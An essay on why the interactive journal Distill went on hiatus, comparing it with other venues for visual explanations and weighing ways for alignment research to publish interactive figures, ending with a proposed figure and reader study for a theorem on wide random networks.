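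The editors had changed their minds considerably in three years. In August 2018 they still thought that *Distill* served the community mainly by making unusual research legitimate. To protect its standing as a primary publication, they considered only articles substantially different from anything formally published elsewhere, and they were wary of it becoming a place for blog posts that accompany papers. This policy probably kept out some useful work, since an interactive companion to an existing paper can save readers a lot of time.

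Conlen reached nearly the opposite diagnosis in the same year as the hiatus. He thought many authors self-published interactive articles because too few outlets would take them, and that there was too little funding. His example is Omar Shehata, who had wanted for years to write an interactive article about the JPEG image format but never had the opportunity, support or incentive. Shehata then wrote it for the Parametric Press, and it was widely read.

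This example fits both diagnoses, because the Press offered its authors technical and design help as well as a place to publish. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a venue. An author who can't build the figures may need an editor's help with them more than a journal's name, but the venue then needs someone to do that work.

### Fifty hours per article

*Distill*'s editors gave this help on top of their regular jobs. Some early articles needed 50 hours of it, and in 2018 the editors gave a range of 20 to 80 hours per article. If all 12 papers published by then were in that range, the total would have been 240 to 960 hours, or 6 to 24 forty-hour weeks, not counting any help with papers the journal rejected.

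Editors also had conflicting roles, since they might spend weeks helping an author and then have to decide whether to reject the result. In 2018 the editors described these dual roles as "paralyzing" and admitted that some authors had received slow and indecisive reviews. Their advice also often came too late, because authors had already settled the foundations of an article before submitting it.

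Sometimes an editor did so much work on an article that the author offered to make them a co-author. Co-authorship would have been fair for tens of hours of work, but a co-author can't judge the article independently. Another editor could take over the decision, but then *Distill* would have published yet another article by one of its editors, which critics already held against it. Editors who declined the offer did an author's share of the work without the credit, even though *Distill* was founded to get people credit for explaining things.

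Distill ended its formal mentoring policy in 2018 and also planned to recruit more unpaid editors, but neither was enough to prevent the hiatus. According to the hiatus notice, each article still took significant work. This was probably because the journal still demanded outstanding communication and few researchers could manage that alone.

In the notice, the editors blame the burnout partly on conflicting goals and standards they couldn't meet. They had also never settled how much they owed to people who submitted articles. Because several volunteers burnt out, the editors suspected the journal's structure was at fault. People closing a project have some reason to blame its structure, but the 2018 update makes the editors' account more credible because it describes many of the same strains when they still hoped to expand into other fields.

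Olah had set high standards for his writing before *Distill* existed. When he moved his writing there in 2017, he said that most posts on his own blog had taken 50 to 200 hours, and that he felt he had to reach the same quality every time. That is hard even for one person writing about subjects he chose, and *Distill*'s editors tried to bring other people's articles up to a similar level.

### The case for self-publication

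The editors expected most research to move to self-publication, as much of physics already had through the preprint site arXiv. Self-publishing authors could publish quickly, in any format, and without fitting a journal's scope. Because arXiv accepted only PDFs, interactive articles would need one-off websites or a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv".

They argue that formal review can be slow because authors have the most at stake but little control, and reviewers are often overloaded. Many authors also show drafts to colleagues before submitting them. This informal review tends to move quickly because the authors organise it themselves, and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know rather than decide whether to accept the paper.

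The editors accepted that journal review can filter out bad work and give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere. But they doubted that it did these things well enough to outweigh its drawbacks, especially for the many papers that only a handful of specialists will read. They preferred to focus reviewers' effort on important or controversial papers, as *Distill* had done in its 2019 discussion of adversarial examples.

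But informal review works best for people who already have the right colleagues. A researcher at a large AI company can probably find someone nearby who understands both neural networks and graphics, while a student at a small university may know nobody who does. Self-publication also doesn't provide the 50 hours of help. If effort and skills are the main obstacles, as the editors believed, self-publication will free the editors from running a journal but won't make the articles easier to produce. The editors might reply that they could then mentor a few people properly, from the start of a project, and become co-authors without a conflict of interest.

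In 2017, Olah had wanted a neutral venue partly because an organisation's blog excludes outside collaborators. The notice suggested one-off websites as a simpler neutral option. Olah's next step, the Transformer Circuits Thread, was a little different because it is on his employer's site. That makes it less neutral, but its authors and editors can work on it as part of their jobs.

### Why nobody took over

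The editors considered handing *Distill* to someone else, but they felt protective of what they called its "weird and idiosyncratic vision" and preferred to preserve the journal as it was. They also thought a half-hearted *Distill* could do harm. Reviews had become slow, and it wasn't clear that they improved the articles enough to be worth the authors' time. People discussing the future of publishing kept citing *Distill* as a model, although its own editors no longer believed in it. And as long as *Distill* existed, someone who could do better might not start.

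That last worry is hard to reconcile with the decision not to hand the journal over. A new team could have inherited its readers, Google Scholar listing and reputation, all of which a new journal would have to build from nothing. Calling the closure a hiatus also gave anyone thinking of starting a similar journal in 2022 a good reason to wait and see whether *Distill* would return.

Oderinwale still saw no successor in April 2025, nearly four years later. If *Distill*'s existence had been the main obstacle for others, one would probably have appeared by then. The lack of a successor fits better with the editors' other explanation, that these articles are very hard to make.

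Oderinwale also thinks that the team "didn't make it easy enough for others to copy their methods", because every article needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, so few groups could do the same. "Every" is too strong, since at least four stand-alone articles in *Distill*'s archive have a single author, including Goh's on momentum, although editors may have supplied some of the missing skills. But the journal's free template didn't help with the figures, and the code for a figure about momentum is little use to someone explaining how a language model stores facts.

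The diagnosis probably explains why *Distill*'s style didn't spread further. It is less convincing about why the journal stopped, because the Parametric Press put much more work into making its methods easy to copy but didn't last as long.

### The Parametric Press

Conlen and Fred Hohman launched the Parametric Press in May 2019 to show what Conlen's Idyll language could do. *Launching the Parametric Press* reports that the first call for proposals drew 34 submissions. Conlen and Hohman accepted seven and published six (five, according to Conlen's dissertation). Each author received $500 to $1,000. Some had never written code, and one was a particle physicist at CERN. The issue had about 150,000 views in its first months.

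The magazine avoided some of *Distill*'s worst problems. It accepted ideas instead of finished drafts, so the editors could help before an article's structure was fixed. They had also made the main decision before the mentoring began. The magazine didn't claim to be an academic journal that judged articles independently, so Conlen and Hohman could co-write the particle physics article with the physicist and put their names on it without undermining the magazine's purpose.

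Publishing still took work. In an interview for Stack Overflow's *The Interactive News Platform for Everyone* (2019), Conlen said he would have liked to publish more than one issue a year, but he had several other projects and a PhD to finish. He planned the second issue, on climate change, for spring 2020. It appears to have come out that October, when Webrecorder's *Web Archives as Digital Publications / Digital Publications as Web Archives* (2020) described it as newly released.

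O'Reilly Media, a publisher of programming books, donated money for both issues, and the company Convex Design added some for the second. As of July 2026, the Parametric Press still listed only those two issues and had posted no closing statement. Conlen completed his dissertation in 2021, so the best guess is that the people who ran the magazine moved on to other work and nobody replaced them, but a shortage of donations would explain the lack of new issues equally well. The magazine stopped even though its editors had removed most of the conflict between mentoring and judging, so *Distill*'s editors may have put slightly too much weight on that conflict and too little on the number of hours the work took.

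### Two venues that lasted

The Pudding has published visual essays, many of them interactive, since 2017. Its team chooses mostly cultural subjects, such as stand-up comedy and the size of women's pockets. Unlike *Distill*'s editors, the people who make the essays earn salaries. The Pudding bases these on pay for other jobs in interactive journalism and data visualisation, so that nobody takes a pay cut when moving from the tech industry.

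The Pudding's money comes from Polygraph, a studio where the same team makes graphics for clients. The team says The Pudding "cannot exist without Polygraph". The essays also bring in clients; Russell Goldenberg told Nieman Lab that each new one usually leads to a few business enquiries. *Distill* had over a million readers but no product or service to sell them.

The Pudding also hires people who can do every step themselves, from reporting to code, which avoids much of the work of coordinating specialists. Its essays aren't tied to the news, so they have no fixed deadlines. The team abandons many ideas partway through, which is easier for salaried staff than for volunteers who have given up their weekends.

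*The Pudding* helps outsiders but limits how much. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the team reported personally answering more than 130 pitches in a year and running a fellowship for three people. For 2025, it decided to take no interns or fellows. *Distill*, by contrast, originally tried to mentor everyone who submitted an article.

VISxAI has survived with a much smaller commitment. It is a workshop at IEEE VIS, a large conference on data visualisation, and invites "explainables" or "explorables" about how AI techniques work. According to VISxAI's *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025), it began in 2018 and reached its eighth edition in November 2025. IEEE VIS's *VISxAI* (2025) lists a 90-minute session and six chairs for that year. One of the chairs was Hohman, so at least one founder of the Parametric Press was still interested in this kind of work.

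| Venue | Active | Output | Who does the work | Reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distill* | 2016–2021 | 41 articles | Authors, with unpaid editors | Burnout, and a theory the editors no longer believed |
| Parametric Press | 2019–2020 | Two issues of about five articles | Authors on small fees, with a small team of editors | None |
| The Pudding | Since 2017 | Visual essays, with no deadlines | Salaried staff, paid for by client work | Hasn't stopped |
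| VISxAI | Since 2018 | One workshop a year | Authors, with conference organisers | Hasn't stopped, as of 2025 |

A workshop's fixed date limits its organisers' workload. The conference supplies the room and the audience, and if one organiser leaves, the others need a replacement for a single event instead of a permanent editor. But a workshop does little for a researcher who has a good idea and can't illustrate it. Four venues are too few to prove much, and they differ in subject and audience as well as in how they pay for the work.

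### Which problems were Distill's own?

Interactive work requires people who can both understand a result and design a figure for it, and such people are scarce. All four venues have had to deal with this shortage. The Pudding hires people with both skills, the Parametric Press combined the skills of several people, and VISxAI relies on authors who already have both or can find a collaborator.

Other problems are common at small journals that rely on volunteers. Editors have day jobs, reviews run late, and in a young field most people know each other. These problems might have been bearable if *Distill*'s editors had only needed to find reviewers and make decisions, as editors at most journals do, but they also redesigned diagrams and rewrote prose.

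*Distill* chose to be both a design studio that helped authors make excellent articles and a journal that judged those articles impartially. Either would have been easier to run alone. The editors insisted on the journal because they thought authors needed academic credit. Once they stopped believing this, they had little reason to put up with the conflicts between the two roles.

The editors could also have paid a designer to take the design work off them. If the designer had no say in which articles the journal accepted, the person mentoring authors would also not have been the one judging their work. This would have been more useful than the editorial board and management layer that Anderson suggested for *Distill* in 2018, advice that Downes quotes and rejects. The Pudding works without a hierarchy, so a lack of management may not have been *Distill*'s problem.

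If a designer charges $100 an hour and spends 50 hours on an article, the design costs $5,000. The Distill Prize's $125,000 endowment would have paid for this on 25 articles. But the donors had given the money for prizes, and a designer who also understood neural networks might have been hard to hire at that rate. Still, $125,000 is a small sum for the companies that employed most of *Distill*'s early authors.

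## How could alignment research publish interactive work now?

*Distill* still takes no submissions, but researchers have more places to publish interactive articles than they had in 2021. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal, has offered a format with interactive figures since November 2025, and LessWrong lets authors embed small programs in their posts. However, a new journal devoted to alignment has decided against interactive figures. It is also still hard to find the hours of design help that *Distill*'s editors gave.

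### What the usual venues allow

Many alignment papers appear first on arXiv, whose *Submission Guidelines* accept figures only as ordinary image files, such as PNG or PDF. Authors can't replace a figure with a link to an interactive version, so each interactive figure also needs a static version. This is extra work, but the paper still makes sense if the interactive version breaks. According to *Ancillary files*, authors who submit in LaTeX can attach data, code and videos, so they could probably include a small simulation for readers to download. arXiv also offers papers as web pages, which *Accessible HTML* calls a work in progress, but it converts them from the LaTeX source, so the figures stay static.

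arXiv's moderators check that a submission is on topic, not that it is correct. They have also become stricter about explanations. Since October 2025, the computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. An article that explains other people's results could easily count as a review. Stanford Digital Repository responded by offering Stanford's own authors a DOI for such papers, which doesn't help an independent researcher.

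In October 2026, arXiv also limited submissions to two a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies to the submitter, so a large team can take turns. Hardly anyone who spends 100 hours on an article will reach it. arXiv set the limit because submissions had grown. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. With that many papers to get through, readers have more use for good explanations.

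Conferences add peer review and academic credit. AAAI's large AI conference had a separate alignment track in 2026 and gave authors three extra days to submit code and supplementary material.

Publishing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum is much faster. *New LessWrong Editor!* describes widgets, written in HTML and JavaScript, that run inside a post. An AI agent can also insert a widget into a draft. LessWrong requires authors to label text that an AI wrote, but it exempts code, including the code in widgets. An AI-written simulation could therefore appear without a label, even though a wrong formula in it would be harder to spot than a mistake in a labeled paragraph.

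Companies can publish whatever they like on their own websites, as Anthropic does in the Transformer Circuits Thread. But outside researchers can't publish there, and the work gets outside review only if the company asks for it.

### A journal for alignment, without sliders

The Alignment Journal aims to be the field's main venue. Its founders think traditional journals are slow and often lack people who know the alignment literature, and that conferences favour short-term gains in model capabilities. Forums are quick, but usually only the most popular posts get a thorough expert review. In September 2026, submissions to the journal were by invitation, and it planned to open them to everyone in October. Two philanthropic funds are paying for it.

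The journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One possible scale is $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. A reviewer who also writes a *reviewer abstract*, a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, gets $300 more. For a 20-page paper, an excellent review that arrives two weeks early and includes the abstract would earn

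2 × (100 + 20 × 20) + 2 × 100 + 300 = $1,500.

The founders expect people to read the journal mainly in a web browser, and they mention a version of *Distill*'s format as a possible layout. But they don't plan to support interactive content, because "we do not think the large effort is worth the modest benefit". They had read *Distill*'s account of its closure and expected to have staff to convert papers into web pages, so this was an informed decision. It also fits the experiments on what readers learn. Their reasoning is less convincing for figures that let readers test a claim, which might suit a journal where authors are asked for arguments "precise enough to be wrong".

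The Alignment Journal will also reject without review interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Much of *Distill*'s Circuits thread might have been rejected on those grounds. Explanatory articles have a better chance, since the journal accepts insightful work that brings existing research together. It normally requires a preprint on a site such as arXiv, but makes exceptions for types of paper that the site doesn't accept.

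TMLR is closer to a successor to *Distill*. Its reviewers judge whether a paper is technically correct rather than how important it seems, and it publishes the review process on the website OpenReview. In its new Beyond PDF format, authors submit a web page that can contain interactive figures and videos. But TMLR doesn't accept submissions that overlap with published work, which seems to rule out an interactive version of a paper already published elsewhere.

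### Who pays, checks and maintains

A new journal is only one option, and authors can combine several. In the table, "checks" means review before publication.

| Option | Example | Who pays | Who checks | Who maintains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | TMLR's Beyond PDF | Sponsors | Reviewers | The journal |
| Self-publication with a template | David Ha's "world models" article | The author | Anyone the author asks | The author |
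| Supplement to a paper | Neuronpedia's Jacobian lens display | The site's funders | The researchers and the site's staff | Neuronpedia |
| Conference blog track | ICLR's blog posts | The author, in time | Anonymous reviewers | The organisers, who host the posts |
| Paid editors or fellowships | The Pudding | Its client work | Its staff | Its staff |
| Shared hosting | Neuronpedia | Grants and Anthropic | Each article's author | Neuronpedia |

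Self-publishing requires the least permission. *Bringing paper to life* presents a free Hugging Face template, inspired by *Distill*, that authors can use without knowing web design. They write in Markdown, a simple text format, and the template handles citations and equations and also produces a PDF. They can embed figures made with common graphics libraries, or small apps that run a model. Someone still has to program the figures and pay for any server they need.

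The blog track at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, is probably the best existing route for explaining someone else's result. ICLR's organisers think few researchers write blog posts because posts earn less recognition than papers, the same complaint that motivated the founding of *Distill*. According to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*, the 2025 track accepted 48 of 96 submissions. That is more than the 41 articles *Distill* published in five years.

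ICLR's blog post track asks for much less work than *Distill* did. Its *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 cites *Distill*'s "100+ hours" as something to avoid, and puts ideas and clear writing ahead of dynamic graphics. Authors can still include interactive figures, and the instructions in ICLR's *A more open process* include a folder for them and a layout called "distill". Reviewers read the working web page, so they can operate the figures before deciding. Authors have to declare conflicts of interest and can't use a post to advertise their own past papers, so the track suits independent explainers better than a team presenting its latest result.

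Paying an editor would address *Distill*'s main problem most directly. The journal published 11 articles in its busiest year, and giving each one 50 hours of help would have taken 550 hours, about a third of a full-time job. The cost also looks small compared with the cost of research. The Alignment Journal's founders estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000, including salaries. Adding $5,000 for a designer would raise that by 2.5% to 10%.

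A fellowship could train researchers to design figures themselves. Some alignment researchers say they learned more from writing an explanation than their readers probably did. If that is common, a fellowship might be worthwhile even if few people read the result. But fellows leave, so the funder should decide beforehand who will repair their figures.

Shared hosting moves that burden from authors to a single host. If Neuronpedia lost its funding, figures in many articles could break at once. Authors can limit the damage by keeping a static copy of each figure, which arXiv requires anyway.

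### Three proposals for clearer research

Oderinwale wants authors to be able to reuse interactive figures as easily as they cite papers. Someone writing about t-SNE could embed a figure that explains it instead of building one. Readers would help edit the explanations, as they do on Wikipedia. Universities and funders would count this work when they assess researchers. A shared publisher would sponsor DOIs for individuals and small journals, who may struggle with the fees and record-keeping.

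Reusable figures make most sense for methods that many papers share. Dozens of articles could use the same explanation of a sparse autoencoder, but a figure for one surprising experiment may never be reused. Open editing is less certain to work. Oderinwale admits that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on arXiv papers, have no comments. The shared DOI publisher seems the easiest part to set up, though by 2021 *Distill*'s editors doubted that formal recognition persuaded many people.

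A second proposal concerns ordinary prose. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, analysed the abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers. They used several measures, including the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Higher scores mean easier text. The NeurIPS average fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024. Adding 11 words to the average sentence, or only 0.13 syllables to the average word, would produce that fall. The formula is crude because it counts seven syllables in "interpretability" whether or not the author explains the word. When Rangarajan and Krishnan asked six language models to judge the abstracts instead, the ratings stayed roughly level until 2022 and then improved.

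One paper proposes seven standards for a trial at NeurIPS 2027, including a plain-language summary, figures that make sense on their own, and no more than two new acronyms per abstract. None requires interactive figures. The paper also reports that the most cited tenth of papers scored 2.1 points higher than the least cited tenth, but the gap is small and easier topics might explain it. The plain-language summary is probably the best idea for alignment, because it takes an hour or two to write and every reader can use it.

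Alignment researchers have also asked for more people to explain existing work, in posts such as *Call for Distillers*. Some hoped early on that AI would do it. In *At what point can large language models start to do distillation*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one person suggested training GPT-3 on forum posts but expected the results to be mostly entertaining. Current models can write competent summaries, so the greater need now is for people who can judge which results deserve a careful explanation and whether the explanation is right.

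### Reasons not to bother

Results can go out of date before an elaborate article about them is ready. For example, an outsider who had spent months on a figure explaining Anthropic's first attribution graphs would have had to rebuild it once the method covered attention. The Alignment Journal seeks claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, and the same test is a sensible way to choose which figures to build.

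Even when a coding agent writes the code, designing a good figure for a difficult result takes someone who understands the result, and that person could often be doing new research instead.

Polish can also make a weak result look stronger than it is. In the discussion of LessWrong's new rules, a commenter describes writing something yourself as a proof of work, and says AI greatly weakens that proof. The same applies to figures. An elaborate simulation used to be a sign that somebody had spent weeks on a subject, but now an agent can make one in an afternoon, so readers who still take polish as a sign of care will be wrong more often. Printing a reviewer's summary of the weaknesses next to the figure would help, but the reviewer would have to be paid.

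For experts, a plain post with open code may be just as good or better, because they can change anything in the code, while a slider lets them change only what its author thought of. *Distill*'s debate about adversarial examples worked with just open code and published replies. But few of *Distill*'s readers opened its notebooks, so code alone leaves out nearly everyone else. The case for a plain post is strongest for papers with a few dozen specialist readers, which includes a lot of alignment research.

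### One figure worth making

A theorem about random neural networks might be a good candidate. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson published it as *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. An anonymous reviewer, whose abstract the Alignment Journal reprints, calls it a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results.

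The conjecture in the title is, roughly, that if a network has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random network, the network's structure contains a short explanation for it. The property here is that no input makes all the outputs negative. Suppose each input to a network consists of 20 yes-or-no values, and the network has 16 outputs, each as likely to be positive as negative. There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, and each makes all the outputs negative with probability 2⁻¹⁶, so we should expect 16 such inputs. If the results for different inputs are independent, the probability of finding none is about e⁻¹⁶, or one in nine million.

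That calculation fails if similar inputs give similar outputs, because then all the expected cases could easily be missing together. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs exactly when their *activation function*, the simple function σ that each neuron applies to its sum, is not a straight line and has an average of zero over a normal distribution.

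The figure should plot how similarly the network responds to two inputs as they pass through its layers. With the weights scaled to keep the signals the same size, a standard calculation for very wide networks gives the correlation at the next layer as

ρ(next) = average of σ(u)σ(v) / average of σ(u)²,

where u and v are normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Take σ(z) = max(0, z) − c, which is the common function that turns negative values into zero, shifted down by c. Its average is zero when c = 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the results are:

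| Shift c | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.399 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0 |

The middle row best shows why a slider would be useful. After ten layers, a shift of 0.3 seems to work, but the correlation never falls below about 0.11. A reader who drags c towards 0.399 would see this minimum fall to zero, then rise again as c moves past 0.399. Readers should also be able to change the number of layers and the starting correlation, and to swap in a straight line, σ(z) = z. Its average is zero, but the correlation stays at 0.5, which shows why the theorem needs both conditions.

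A second control could set the width and run real random networks in the browser, plotting their correlations as dots around the calculated curve. The dots should scatter widely with 50 neurons per layer and lie much closer to the curve with 1,000. This would show readers what "very wide" means and help the author catch a wrong formula. None of it needs a server. Someone other than Dunbar and Aaronson could submit it to ICLR's blog track, or anyone could post it on LessWrong as a widget.

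The figure would illustrate the theorem but provide no evidence for the conjecture, because it doesn't show whether short explanations exist. The text should say so next to the sliders, and a test of the article should check whether readers noticed.

To run that test, a researcher could randomly assign graduate students in mathematics and computer science to three versions of the page. The first would have the sliders, the second would show the same plot frozen at the three shifts in the table, and the third would have the text and a short program to run. Everyone would then predict what happens with functions they hadn't seen. For example, tanh should work because its positive and negative halves cancel out, but tanh + 0.1 should not. A final question would ask whether the page gave any evidence for the conjecture. If the slider group did best on the predictions but worst on that question,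 the sliders would have helped readers understand the theorem but also led them to overestimate the evidence for the conjecture.

Reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups takes about 64 people per group, or 192 for three groups. The researcher should specify in advance that the main comparison is between sliders and frozen plots, and repeat the questions a month later. If the frozen plots do as well as the sliders both times, the researcher can publish three curves in a PDF, which needs no maintenance.
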